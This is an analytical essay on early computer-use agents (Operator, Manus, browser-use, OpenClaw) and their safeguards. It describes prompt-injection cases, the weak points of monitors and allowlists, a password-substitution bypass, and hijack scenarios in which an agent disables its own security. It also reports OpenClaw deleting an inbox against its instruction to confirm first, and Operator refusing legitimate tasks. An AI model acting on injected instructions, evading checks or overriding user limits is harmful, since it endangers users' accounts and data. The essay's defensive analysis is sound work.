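OpenAI released a computer-use agent called Operator on 23 January 2025, three months after the first launch. It used a browser running on OpenAI's servers, and at first only people who paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro could use it. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, found its interface very similar to Anthropic's October demonstration. But Operator had more built-in protection, and OpenAI published test results for most of it. OpenAI had reportedly delayed the release over prompt injection, and during that delay people at the company accused Anthropic of having been careless.

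### From the first report to the release

Operator fits the description of the web agent in The Information's report of 7 February 2024, published more than eleven months before the release. The Information also wrote that OpenAI was "hustling" to release an agent as rivals like Google caught up, so OpenAI was under competitive pressure eight months before Anthropic's beta.

The earliest known mention of a release date for Operator came after the first computer-use agent had launched. On 13 November 2024, OpenAI's leaders told a staff meeting that they planned to release Operator in January as a research preview and through the API, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024). One of Bloomberg's sources said that, of OpenAI's several agent projects, the closest to completion was a general-purpose tool for the web browser.

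On 7 January 2025, The Information reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed the release, according to a later update to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024). An OpenAI employee told The Information that an agent controlling a computer faces more of these attacks than a chatbot and can do more damage when one succeeds.

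It is unclear what OpenAI had delayed, since it kept to its November plan for the research preview. It may have hoped to release Operator earlier, in which case the delay could have begun before the first launch. Or the report may have meant only that OpenAI was behind its rivals. OpenAI did delay the API, however, leaving it out of the January release and warning that it would create new ways to attack, because developers could use it to control whole computers, not just browsers. An API version existed by 23 May 2025, when OpenAI (2025) moved the consumer product to a newer model, o3, and kept the older one for developers.

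Shortly before the release, the software engineer Tibor Blaho found hidden Operator controls in ChatGPT's Mac app and unpublished test results on OpenAI's website. All Global News' *OpenAI Agent Tool Release Date*, apparently a rewrite of a TechCrunch article, gives the agent's score on OSWorld as 38.1 per cent. Anthropic had reported a best score of 22.0 per cent in October. Two other leaked figures match those OpenAI published days later, so the leak was probably genuine. If so, OpenAI was about to release a considerably stronger agent than Anthropic's and had more reason to protect it.

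### The criticism of Anthropic

Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, which relays The Information's January report, gives the fullest account of the mood inside OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees were surprised by what they saw as a "laissez faire" attitude at Anthropic, which had acknowledged that prompt injection was a serious risk but had only advised developers to isolate the agent from sensitive data.

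Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in public. According to The Decoder, he criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards and said that OpenAI would have faced "tons of hate" for doing the same. All Global News reports that he wrote on X that he could only imagine the "negative reactions". His exact words are uncertain, but the two accounts agree on his point.

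These views come from a competitor. OpenAI had no agent on the market at the time, so it had an obvious interest in presenting its delay as caution. Researchers, including former employees, had also accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety, which gave it a motive to draw attention to another company's conduct. Still, the factual part of the complaint is largely right, because Anthropic did leave isolation and confirmation to its customers.

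Zaremba was also complaining about a double standard. If critics would have punished OpenAI for an identical release, then Anthropic's reputation for caution let it launch with less protection than a less trusted company could. That would weaken the argument that a careful company should go first, because people may have judged the launch by Anthropic's reputation and not by what it shipped. But Zaremba was guessing how people would have reacted to OpenAI, and Anthropic did face some criticism.

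### How Operator's safeguards worked

OpenAI staff first attacked a version of Operator that had no safeguards. OpenAI then added some safeguards and gave access to vetted outside testers in twenty countries. These testers built mock websites and emails so that their attacks would not hurt anyone, and OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst cases.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) groups the risks by their source. A user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a mistake, or a website may attack the agent.

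To guard against harmful users, OpenAI mainly trained Operator to refuse harmful requests. In tests, it refused 97 per cent of tasks involving illicit activities and 100 per cent of searches for sensitive personal data. OpenAI also blocked certain websites and planned to use software and human reviewers to look for abuse after the release. This caution made Operator less useful. In a test of whether models accept requests they should accept, Operator passed 55 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it on.

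Operator also refused some legitimate tasks, such as bank transactions and share trading, because a mistake would do too much harm. It refused 94 per cent of such requests in a synthetic test that OpenAI created.

OpenAI tested how often the model made mistakes by running it without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were more serious, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

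OpenAI's main remedy was to make the agent ask for confirmation. Operator can find a pair of shoes, go to the shop's checkout page and fill in the form, but it should ask the user before it places the order. It should also ask before it sends an email or deletes a calendar event. Across 607 test tasks, it asked on 92 per cent of the occasions when OpenAI's policy required it to. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent. This estimate seems to depend on users reading what they approve, which becomes less likely the more often the agent asks.

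On sensitive sites such as email, OpenAI's "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Many early users of Anthropic's agent liked to walk away while it worked, and watch mode kept Operator's users from doing so on these sites. But it could detect only whether the user was active on the page, not whether they were paying attention, and OpenAI published no success rate for it.

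The day before the release, The Decoder reported that ChatGPT showed the agent's browser in a small window and that users could also take over the screen at any time. Taking over is useful if the agent gets stuck or reaches a step the user would rather do personally. OpenAI did not describe or measure this feature in the system card, so there is no evidence of how often users took over in time to prevent a mistake.

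OpenAI tested the model against prompt injection using 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. Without safeguards, the model followed the injected instruction in 62 per cent of cases. Adding warnings to its prompt reduced this to 47 per cent, and the rate for the finished model was 23 per cent. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one to be truly concerning. Because OpenAI chose attacks that had worked before, 23 per cent is not an estimate of how often a new attack would succeed.

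In one case that OpenAI counted as a success, a user asked Operator to check their email. Operator found a message that appeared to be from the user, asking it to complete a survey at a link. It told the user about the message and asked whether to go ahead before opening the link. The attack would therefore fail only if the user remembered that they hadn't sent the email.

A separate model, the prompt injection monitor, checked the screen while Operator worked and paused the agent if it detected a possible attack. The monitor caught all but one of 77 attacks from the testing sessions, and the one it missed had not worked on Operator. It also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. In Khodayari and Acharya's survey of the web, only about one page in 100,000 contained an embedded instruction. If injected text is anywhere near as rare in ordinary use, nearly all the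 monitor's warnings would be false alarms, and users might learn to dismiss them.

The monitor was easy to update. After one testing session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share it detected from 79 to 99 per cent within a day. OpenAI expected attackers to invent new methods after the release, and the lower figure may better indicate how many of those the monitor would detect at first, because it was measured before OpenAI had updated the monitor for the new attacks.

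### The Preparedness scores

OpenAI also rated Operator under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks that resembles Anthropic's ASL system. Operator scored "Medium" for persuasion and "Low" for cyber security, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "Medium" or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI carried over the persuasion and cyber security scores from GPT-4o and ran new tests only on autonomy and biological threats.

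In the biological tests, Operator succeeded 1 per cent of the time. It reached the upload step on a DNA supplier's website in all ten attempts, but it misread long genetic sequences on the screen. The autonomy tests measured whether it could obtain money and computing power for itself. It registered with a cloud provider and started a virtual machine in 60 per cent of attempts, but it created a Bitcoin wallet in only 10 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI found that Operator usually read keys and wallet addresses off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and so got characters wrong.

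The low scores therefore partly reflect the agent's clumsiness with a screen. A later version with better vision or a command line might score higher without reasoning any better. Like Anthropic's ASL-2 finding, the ratings also had little relevance to prompt injection, but OpenAI published separate measurements of the more ordinary failures.

### Compared with Anthropic's beta

Operator had confirmation requests, pauses and monitoring on by default, while Anthropic's customers in October 2024 had to build most of these safeguards themselves. OpenAI also ran the browser on its own servers, so the agent did not work directly on a user's laptop. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI published an attack success rate, though an unflattering one, and enough detail for a competitor to copy the general design of the monitor and watch mode.

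Some of the difference in built-in protection between Operator and Anthropic's beta comes from the kind of product. OpenAI was selling to consumers, who can't be expected to write their own approval step, and OpenAI could pause the agent because it ran the browser. Anthropic was selling a component to developers. OpenAI later offered a component of its own, which also left the developer's software to operate the mouse and keyboard. By July 2025 a hobby project was using both companies' APIs to control an emulated Macintosh. A fair comparison would be between Anthropic's beta and OpenAI's component, where the gap in protection is likely to be smaller.

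OpenAI also restricted access more than Anthropic, whose beta was open to any developer. Operator's price kept most people out. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it was releasing the product slowly for safety. A high price is a crude way to limit a release because it selects users by budget rather than by ability to supervise an agent, but it did keep the number of users small while OpenAI looked for problems.

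### ChatGPT agent and Atlas

When OpenAI moved Operator to the o3 model in May 2025, it kept the same layers of protection. On 17 July it released a successor, ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with OpenAI's research agent. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, prices started at $20, so six months after Operator's release a high price no longer limited the number of users.

ChatGPT agent was also much more capable. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* describes a virtual computer with a text browser, a visual browser, a command line and connections to other services. Operator's difficulty copying long keys off the screen had lowered its autonomy score, and the command line meant the new model no longer had to copy them that way. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the new model could help a novice cause severe biological harm,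 but as a precaution it applied the safeguards for a model that could. OpenAI therefore had about six months to learn from a weak agent.

OpenAI then built its agent into its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, released on 21 October 2025. Operator had worked in a separate browser on OpenAI's servers, but the agent in Atlas could use accounts the user was already signed in to. Google made the same change three months later with auto browse in Chrome. OpenAI did offer a logged-out mode in Atlas, in which the agent could not access any account without specific approval.

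Willison wrote that the security and privacy risks of such browsers "still feel insurmountably high to me". As far as he could tell at the launch, the main defence was expecting users to watch the agent at all times. OpenAI's launch post mostly referred readers to the three-month-old system card for ChatGPT agent, a different product. Dane Stuckey, the company's head of information security, posted a longer explanation the next day. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) called it the most detail he had seen so far. OpenAI had been more forthcoming when it released Operator, even though Atlas exposed its users to more risk.

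That December, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and that AI browsers will probably always be vulnerable to some attacks (Nolan, 2025). The statement accompanied a security update to Atlas. OpenAI had found a new class of attacks through automated testing, and responded by retraining the model and strengthening the safeguards around it.

In that testing, according to The Decoder, OpenAI trains one model by trial and error to attack the agent. The attacking model writes an injection, simulates how the agent would respond, revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the kinds of attack that work. The method is promising, but it counts slightly against the early-learning claim, because OpenAI found these attacks through its own testing rather than through public use.

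OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, published on 11 March 2026, added that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a criminal tricks a person with a plausible story. A monitor can learn to recognise text that tells an agent to ignore its instructions, but a polite email that gives a believable reason to forward a document is much harder to recognise.

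The agents were a commercial disappointment as well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that 2025 would bring agents able to "materially change the output of companies". Palazzolo and Muppidi look back on that forecast as unfulfilled in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* In early 2026 OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger to lead its next generation of personal agents. He wanted to build an agent simple enough for his mother to use. He had previously created OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes full control of a computer and, according to Tech Brew, has no guardrails by default.

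### Whether the first launch hurried OpenAI

Anthropic's launch may have pushed OpenAI into releasing its agent sooner than it would have otherwise. The best evidence is that no release date for Operator is known from before Anthropic's launch on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's leaders gave their staff one three weeks later. Operator was also incomplete when it came out in January, and OpenAI might have waited longer if it had no rivals. Operator had no API, struggled with slideshows and calendars, and still followed injected instructions in nearly a quarter of OpenAI's test scenarios.

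The other reading is that OpenAI kept to its own schedule and used the time to add protection. It had been building agents since at least February 2024 and already wanted to release one quickly because of Google. Bloomberg also mentions diminishing returns from bigger models, a motive unrelated to Anthropic. OpenAI did not move its January date forward when Google previewed Mariner on 11 December. If The Information was right about the delay, OpenAI held its agent back over a security problem while a competitor's was already on sale, which is hard to explain if its main aim was to catch up.

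The delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the account of it comes from unnamed people, probably including employees who had an interest in making OpenAI look careful, and it is unclear how long the delay lasted. OpenAI waited until it thought the remaining risk was acceptable for a small group of users, and competition may well have influenced that judgement. It had not solved prompt injection, and later said it might never do so. The safeguards are firmer evidence, because OpenAI described and measured them in detail. Outside testing in twenty countries, a separate monitor and a 607-task evaluation would have been difficult to improvise between late October and January, though not impossible for a company of OpenAI's size.

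The second reading is more likely, at least for the safeguards. The employees and Zaremba treated Anthropic's launch as an example of what not to do, and Zaremba's remark suggests that OpenAI was more afraid of criticism than impressed by its competitor. The effect on Operator's release date is harder to judge, because Anthropic's launch could have brought it forward by some weeks without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

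If OpenAI would have kept the same timetable regardless of what Anthropic did, the public would have waited three more months for a frontier laboratory's agent had Anthropic held back. Even then, they would have had only a browser agent, available to people willing to pay $200 a month. Developers would have waited at most seven months for something like Anthropic's beta. Rivals were not about to release the same thing in October 2024, but they were close enough that Anthropic would have gained little time by holding back alone.

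## Manus, March 2025

Butterfly Effect, a start-up that Xiao Hong founded in China in 2022, opened Manus to invited users on 6 March 2025, six weeks after OpenAI released Operator. The firm's earlier product, Monica, was a browser extension that put several companies' chatbots in one place. Unlike Google and OpenAI, which each trained the model behind their agent, Butterfly Effect relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had therefore helped to make its own competitor possible, so a small firm's working agent is weaker evidence than it looks that such agents were coming whatever Anthropic did.

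### How the agent worked

Manus was a general agent, meant to take a request and return finished work. *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (The Decoder, 2025) describes one of the company's examples, in which Manus responded to a request for an analysis of Tesla's shares by producing an interactive dashboard at a public web address.

The fullest description of how Manus divided the work is *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*, Tizkova's case study for the company that supplied its virtual machines. A planner agent breaks the request into subtasks, and executor agents carry them out with 27 tools for operating a web browser, running terminal commands, and creating, editing or deleting files. The agents work on a virtual machine in the cloud with its own operating system, so they can install software as needed.

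Butterfly Effect first tried containers, which took 10 to 20 seconds to start and lacked some functions of a full operating system. E2B's machines start in about 150 milliseconds, and the team had them working in half a day. Tizkova estimates that building the equivalent would have taken three to five engineers several months. She has a commercial interest in the comparison, but her account suggests that by early 2025 a start-up had to build little for itself.

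That July, the company's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, explained the software around the model in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025). He wrote that Manus runs a version of the agent loop in which the model chooses a tool at each step and the software adds the result to a record of the task. A typical task takes about 50 steps. An agent that was 98 per cent accurate at each step and could not recover from mistakes would finish only 36 per cent of such tasks. Ji therefore leaves failed actions in the record so that the model can see what went wrong and try something else. The agent also keeps rewriting a to-do list, which moves its goals to the end of the record, where the model is less likely to lose track of them.

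The software can restrict which tools the model may choose. When the user sends a new message, for instance, Manus has to reply before it acts. The software enforces such restrictions by fixing the opening of the model's output so that the model can only continue with the name of a permitted tool. The browser tools' names share one prefix and the command-line tools' names share another, so the software can allow or exclude a whole group at once.

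Manus was only roughly equivalent to Anthropic's desktop agent, because much of what it did was writing and running code, which doesn't require clicking.

Early testers were mostly enthusiastic, and some compared Manus to DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up that surprised American labs that January. Butterfly Effect claimed that Manus beat OpenAI's research agent on GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants, but The Decoder noted that the company had disclosed too little for anyone to check this easily. Fortune (2025) reported that other users found Manus slow and prone to crashes and factual mistakes. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University who had tried it, called it "a half-finished product" and suspected that the company hoped to attract investors by being first. Zhang Tao, a co-founder, admitted that the infrastructure had been meant only for demonstrations.

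### Which models Manus used

The launch video mentioned only "several distinct models". An X user called Jian then asked Manus for the code that ran in its sandbox, and the agent provided it. Jian concluded from the code that Manus was using Claude Sonnet with 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source library that lets a model operate a browser. Ji confirmed the basic design and said Manus used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and several versions of Alibaba's openly available Qwen models that his team had fine-tuned. The team was also testing the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

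The label "v1" helps to settle whether Manus used Anthropic's computer-use feature. Ji probably meant the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024, four months before the upgrade that brought computer use. Anthropic never offered the feature for the original model. Manus also operated its browser through Browser Use, and Ji describes tools that his own team had named and organised. Butterfly Effect therefore almost certainly bought Claude as a general model and supplied the tools it acted through. Manus launched without moving to the October upgrade, so Anthropic's work on accurate clicking was probably not important to the product.

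It is less clear how much of the work Claude did. Jian's finding suggests that Claude chose at least some of the actions, but Ji's statements don't specify which tasks went to the Qwen models.

### A rival built on Anthropic's model

Manus supports the replaceability claim if we consider only the decision to launch first. Butterfly Effect could probably have built the same product if Anthropic had never offered computer use, because the product needed only a general model that was already on sale. Work on Manus began in October 2024, the same month Anthropic released its computer-use beta. The timing may well be a coincidence, since Manus's creators were inspired by Cursor, an AI tool for programmers.

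If the question is whether Anthropic could have kept such agents off the market for longer, Manus does not support the claim that others would have released them anyway. Anthropic supplied the model Manus used, and could have refused or set stricter conditions. Manus therefore doesn't show that customers would have had the same kind of agent without Anthropic.

Any count of competitors has the same problem. If ten start-ups released agents that ran on Claude, the count would include ten rivals, yet one decision at Anthropic could delay them all. Mariner and Operator are better evidence for replaceability because Anthropic had no control over the models they used.

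A supplier can also influence a rival more directly than by setting an example, because it can put safety requirements in a contract and end the contract if the customer ignores them. At least one large developer is willing to cut off a well-known customer. OpenAI will stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November 2026 because SpaceX bought the company, according to TMTPost's *刚和扎克伯格“分手”，Manus就成了Meta的大麻烦*. That decision was about ownership, not safety, but Anthropic could have cut off an agent it considered careless in the same way.

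### Whether another model would have served

A defender of the replaceability claim can reply that Butterfly Effect would have used a different model. Ji's design makes this plausible. His team considered training its own agent model on an open-source foundation but decided against it because each round of improvement would have taken weeks instead of hours. It chose instead to build on frontier models and keep the product "orthogonal to the underlying models", so that Manus would benefit from progress by any supplier.

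On 11 March, five days after the launch, Butterfly Effect also announced a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team to run all of Manus's functions without Claude, on Chinese models and computing platforms, according to TechNode (2025). The company presumably did not think that only Claude could do the job.

Manus could have chosen from several other models by then. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4o, and Google had announced Gemini 2.0 the previous December. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January with open weights, so anyone could download and run it, and Alibaba released a new reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on the day Manus launched. OpenAI had left the model behind Operator out of its API in January, but Manus needed a model that could write code and choose sensibly among a few dozen tools, not one trained to click. The Claude model it used was almost nine months old.

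The choice of Claude is still evidence that the alternatives were worse for this purpose. Ji's team already had Qwen models it had trained itself, but it used Claude alongside them, and when it looked for an improvement, it tested another Claude model. Small differences between models also compound over 50 steps. If a substitute got each step right 96 per cent of the time instead of 98, the share of tasks finished without a mistake would fall from 36 to 13 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but a slightly weaker model could have turned a product that impressed people into one that mostly failed.

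Events in China also make substitution look harder than the partnership with Alibaba implied. Leading American models were not available there, so Butterfly Effect designed Manus for customers abroad. The all-Qwen version would have brought it to Chinese users, but the company shelved it in mid-2025, when it moved its headquarters to Singapore. ITHome's *Manus：正组建团队开发面向国内市场的产品，与国产模型厂商合作稳步进行中* reported that in September 2026 the company was still assembling a team to develop a product for China and working with Chinese model makers. The move, a sale to Meta and pressure from regulators may explain most of the delay, so it is not a clean test of how hard substitution was. Still, suppliers' decisions about where to offer their models affected who could use Manus.

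Butterfly Effect could probably have released some version of Manus without Anthropic, most likely on an OpenAI model. It might have come out later or worked less well, but Ji does not compare the same software running on different models, which would show how much worse it would have been. The reply is strongest for open-weight models such as Qwen, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. But it is a weaker argument than the original, because it uses Manus as evidence only that an Anthropic customer might have found another supplier, rather than that a rival shipped independently of Anthropic.

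### Who controlled the safeguards

The main protection Butterfly Effect disclosed was isolation. The company describes the Manus sandbox as a "fully isolated cloud virtual machine" assigned to each task, so a mistake in one task should not affect another or damage the user's own computer. Anthropic had recommended this kind of separation to its customers in October 2024, and Manus included it by default. However, the machine was connected to the internet, and isolation does not protect an account the user has signed in to from inside the sandbox.

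Tizkova writes that Manus also pauses when it has to check something with the user, needs a password for a website or meets a CAPTCHA. Instructions that circulated online after the launch tell the agent to suggest that users take control of the browser for sensitive operations. Their authenticity is uncertain, because Ji said that prompts extracted from Manus were typically hallucinated. Even if they are real, they are weaker than Google's rule that Mariner must obtain confirmation before a purchase, because they rely on the model to recognize when an operation is sensitive.

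Dividing the work between agents offered little obvious protection against prompt injection. The executor had no access to information held by the planner and other components, which kept the record short and, according to Ji, explained the hallucinated prompts. But the executor also used the tools, so text on a hostile web page would reach a model that could act on it. Google later added its separate critic to Chrome to address this problem.

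The agent had given Jian, a stranger, its runtime code on request, which was a minor security lapse. Ji replied that the code was only lightly disguised and just received commands from the agents. That is a reasonable answer about the code, but it is less reassuring when an agent may have a user's private files on the same machine.

Ji and Tizkova discuss speed, cost and reliability at length, but neither mentions prompt injection or gives an attack success rate. OpenAI had published such figures for Operator that January. Ji presents excluding groups of tools as a way to stop the model from choosing the wrong tool. It could also serve as a safeguard, for example by blocking the terminal while the agent reads an unfamiliar website.

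Anthropic's ASL-2 measures applied to the general model, but its extra classifiers and advice from October 2024 were aimed at the computer-use feature. A customer that connected the general model to a browser through its own tools could easily miss the advice, and the classifiers may not have recognised what the customer was doing.

Manus then changed owners twice, and each time the company said that its founders would stay in charge. When Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, Xiao promised that the deal would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made" (Fortune, 2025). On 27 April 2026, China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the purchase. Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again and that its founding team would continue to lead it, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*).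 A person close to the deal told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that Tencent and other investors had bought the shares back from Meta, and that Chinese investors were now the leading owners (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*).

The founders have meanwhile let the agent do more outside its sandbox. Manus 2.0, released on 28 September 2026, can operate a user's own computer remotely. ITHome reports that it works in a separate, visible workspace during sessions the user authorises, and uses only the files, browsers and apps the user approves. Butterfly Effect designed these limits itself, as it had the earlier ones.

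Manus still uses Claude, according to company material cited by TMTPost, but it now chooses between Claude, GPT and other models for each task. Anthropic therefore has less power over Manus than it had in March 2025. If Anthropic demanded stricter safeguards today, Butterfly Effect could switch to another supplier, probably much more easily than when Manus launched.

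## Open-source browser agents, from browser-use to OpenClaw

Manus operated its browser through browser-use, a free library that anyone can download, change and run. Connecting it to a model gives users a working browser agent without buying one from a start-up or a frontier laboratory. If two people can build such a library in a few days, one laboratory's restraint will do little to keep agents from the public. Open-source projects therefore look like good evidence for the replaceability claim. They are much worse evidence for the example-setting claim, because Anthropic's safety advice was public before browser-use existed, and users of the library were still mostly left to protect themselves.

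### How an open-source agent works

An open-source agent is software that runs the agent loop around a model from elsewhere. In *Launch HN*, Magnus Müller, one of browser-use's two founders, posting as MagMueller, explained how browser-use did this in February 2025. The software makes a numbered list of everything on the page that a person could operate, such as buttons, drop-down menus and text boxes, and sends it to the model with the task. The model might reply with a command to enter "Hello World" in element 3, and the software then types the words using Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers from code.

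This design avoids the clicking problem that held back screen-driven agents, because the model picks a number from a list instead of giving pixel coordinates. Müller wrote that on most pages the code was enough without a picture. A general model with no training in computer use could therefore operate a browser, and the founders could offer a choice of Gemini, Claude, Qwen or DeepSeek-R1.

The library now gives the model more freedom. In the version that Zunic (2026) describes in *browser-use 1.0.8*, the model writes a short Python program at each step. According to Browser Use, the founders' company, the software runs the program in the browser and returns the output, for up to 100 steps by default. A program can do many things at once, so it is harder to check in advance than a command to click element 3.

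Open-source software of this kind differs from an open-weight agent model such as UI-TARS, which TikTok's owner ByteDance trained to operate a screen and released for anyone to download. People can run UI-TARS on their own hardware without an outside supplier, but anyone who runs browser-use with Claude sends every step to Anthropic and pays for it. Browser Use has since released its own open-weight model, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Browser Use's *Our First Open-Source LLM* claims that the model completes 200 tasks for a dollar. The company does not host the model, so users have to run it themselves.

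### Whether Anthropic's launch prompted browser-use

The timing suggests that Anthropic's launch, the first, might have prompted browser-use. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the browser-use repository to 31 October 2024, nine days after that launch. Müller and his co-founder, Gregor Zunic, say they built the prototype in four days, according to Data Phoenix, so they could have started after seeing Anthropic's announcement.

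In their own accounts, they do not mention Anthropic as a reason. In January 2025, Browser Use explained that they had started "because it simply wasn't possible to use the Browser with any LLM". They may have meant that Anthropic had just made this possible for one model and they wanted it for all of them, but they may equally have been describing a gap they had noticed earlier. According to Müller, the two had begun coding a decade before with bots that automated browser tasks, moved into machine learning, and then wondered how hard it could be to connect language models to the web.

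The founders presumably knew about Anthropic's feature by early November, because people mentioned it when the founders first showed browser-use online. One developer in that discussion offered a Chrome extension for running Claude's computer use. Anthropic's launch therefore led directly to at least one small project, although the extension, unlike browser-use, depended on Anthropic's model.

There is also good evidence that open-source browser agents were coming anyway. Suchintan and Shu (2024) announced the cloud version of Skyvern in *Launch HN* on 24 October 2024, two days after Anthropic's launch, and they already had an open-source repository for it. Like browser-use, Skyvern took a goal in ordinary language and worked through a website to achieve it. In *Episode 192* of their podcast on open-source start-ups, Robby and Tim mention many similar projects before and after browser-use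 that never caught on.

Anthropic's launch also gave these projects little they needed. Its demonstration code ran a Linux desktop in a container, whereas browser-use worked from a page's code in an ordinary browser. In Sacra's *David Mlcoch, co-founder & CEO of Asteroid, on browser automation*, Mlcoch, whose company builds browser agents, said Anthropic's first version "wasn't very usable". He said capable models arrived in January or February 2025, around the time OpenAI released Operator. Anthropic's launch may have influenced which week Müller and Zunic started, but without it someone would very probably have published a popular library of this kind within months.

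Later launches had a clearer effect on how many people used the library. Four days after OpenAI released Operator, Browser Use began selling a hosted version for $30 a month because its online community had been asking for one. OpenAI was still withholding Operator's API for safety reasons, and Browser Use told developers who needed one, "don't wait for the Open AI Operator API to be released!" OpenAI's caution gave a less cautious company a selling point, much as the replaceability claim predicts, although a browser library was not a full substitute for an API that could control whole computers.

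Manus had a similar effect that March. TechCrunch's *Browser Use, one of the tools powering Manus, is also going viral* reports that the library's daily downloads rose from about 5,000 to 28,000 in a week, after a post about Manus's use of it spread online. Browser Use had about 25,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in January 2025, and Ecosyste.ms recorded 77,321 a year later. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to users, but the growth is large. It also shows that a well-publicised agent creates demand for other agents of its kind, including those with fewer safeguards, and anyone defending a careful launch has to count that against it.

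### The protections in browser-use

Anthropic advised isolating agents and keeping login details away from them, but browser-use's instructions in February 2025 included a way to connect the agent to the user's everyday Chrome browser. A commenter on Müller's post, who was building a competing product, objected that this meant starting Chrome in a debugging mode with the user's passwords and accounts available, so an attack on the agent could spread to the whole computer. Zunic replied that browsers used in production run inside containers anyway, but this did not help a person who had followed the instructions on a laptop. The project still lets users reuse a Chrome profile with saved logins.

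Early versions also turned off some of the browser's security features by default, because those features stopped certain pages from working properly with the agent.

*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) contains the most detailed review of browser-use's code. The review found only one security mechanism, a list of websites to which a developer could confine the agent, and it found a way around that list. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. It was especially serious because browser-use replaced a password with a placeholder before the model saw it, then put the real password back into the model's output. If text on a web page caused the agent to enter the placeholder on an attacker's site, the software could fill in the real password there, which the list was supposed to prevent.

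The review also criticised the software for putting text from outside websites at the end of its prompts. Language models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a prompt than to the middle, so this put an attacker's instruction in one of the most influential positions. The reviewers concluded that the open-source version was not intended for production use as it stood, because it lacked critical defences and any way to monitor the agent's security while it ran.

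Developers can now add more protection. Browser Use's *Secure Setup* shows them how to restrict the agent to named sites, filter sensitive data out of what the model receives and disable the browser's default extensions. These settings appear in a separate configuration, so a beginner who copies the project's standard example gets none of them. agent-browser's *Security* explains that this tool too imposes no restrictions on navigation, actions or output unless the developer asks for them. *Browser Use Desktop Agent Security Risks*, by the security firm Adversa AI, found no approval step in the default setup of Browser Use's desktop product. It cites independent research in which prompt injection succeeded against browser-use between 46 and 87 per cent of the time. Adversa AI benefits when customers worry about such risks, and an attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers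 choose, but these figures are well above the 23 per cent that OpenAI reported for the finished Operator model on attacks that had worked before.

In one respect, Browser Use competed in the opposite direction from a race to the top. It advertises a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out bots, along with "stealth" browsers that are harder to detect. In 2025, a commenter asked for an easy way for website administrators to recognise and block the agent. The founders left this to the sites, saying that those that did not want agents would find ways to keep them out.

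### OpenClaw

OpenClaw came out in November 2025, after Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published advice or technical designs for making agents safer. It runs on the user's own computer and can act without a new request each time. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful with complete access to the user's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, programs and messaging apps. It is more than a browser agent because it can do much of its work through files and commands instead of clicking.

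That access makes prompt injection more dangerous than it was in Operator's remote browser. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw typically has the same privileges as the user, and that its main session runs outside any sandbox by default. OpenClaw can also edit its own program files. An attacker could therefore hide an instruction in a document or search result that makes the agent change its own settings and switch off its security features, making later attacks easier. On a computer that allows administrative commands without a password, a hijacked agent could change the user's password and keep control of the machine.

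The best-known failure involved no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox at speed. She could not stop it from her phone and wrote that she "had to RUN" to the computer it was running on. Her safeguard was an instruction, which the model could fail to follow. Josh Devon, whose team built a security extension for OpenClaw, commented on the Krebs on Security article that a separate program should instead intercept each action and block any that a fixed rule forbids. Google had publicly described a version of this for Chrome two months earlier.

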